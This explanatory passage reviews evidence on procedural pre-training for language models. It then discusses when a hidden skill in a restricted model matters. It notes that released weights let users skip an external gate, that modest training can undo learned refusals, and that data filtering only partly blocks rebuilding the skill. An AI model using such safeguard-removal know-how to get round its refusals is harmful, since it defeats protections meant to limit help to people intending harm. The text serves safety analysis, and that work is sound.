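Other researchers disagree about how much procedural training helps with language. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports better language modelling and modest gains on reasoning benchmarks. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced a 5.4% improvement in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But with smaller random starting values for the token embeddings, the model without procedural training improved more, and the gap closed. The result of a comparison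 with "an untrained network of the same size" therefore also depends on that network's starting values.

With the best starting values for each method, procedural training still helped when models had only 50 or 100 million tokens of natural language, but the advantage was gone by 1 billion. When Stern and colleagues gave both approaches the same total computing power, procedural training never beat training on natural language alone. Models also forgot their procedural skills as they learned language. The experiments did not include the list-processing tasks behind Jiang and colleagues' 55% figure, so they do not directly refute it. The evidence for reusable skills is strong for small algorithmic tasks but much weaker for language.

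### When a hidden skill matters

A hidden skill matters little if users can reach the model only through a reliable gate that they cannot alter, because they get the same refusals whether the skill is hidden or absent. Keeping the skill can even be useful, since the owner can later widen the specialist's scope without retraining it, or let a trusted employee override a mistaken refusal.

If the owner releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the external gate, and a modest amount of training can undo a learned refusal. The only remaining protection is the difficulty of rebuilding the skill. Among the methods that have undergone long recovery tests, data filtering makes rebuilding hardest, but Maiwald and colleagues report costs that suggest it would not stop a determined person with suitable data.

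A hidden skill also matters when the gate makes mistakes. Suppose a gate lets through 80 of 200 medical questions sent to the tax assistant. A model that scores 70% on such questions gives 56 right answers and 24 wrong ones. If the skill is absent and the model guesses, it gives 20 right answers and 60 wrong ones. For a dangerous subject, the owner would prefer the model that guesses, because it gives less help to someone who intends harm. For ordinary medical questions from confused customers, the guessing model is worse, so an owner who removes the skill needs a reliable gate even more.
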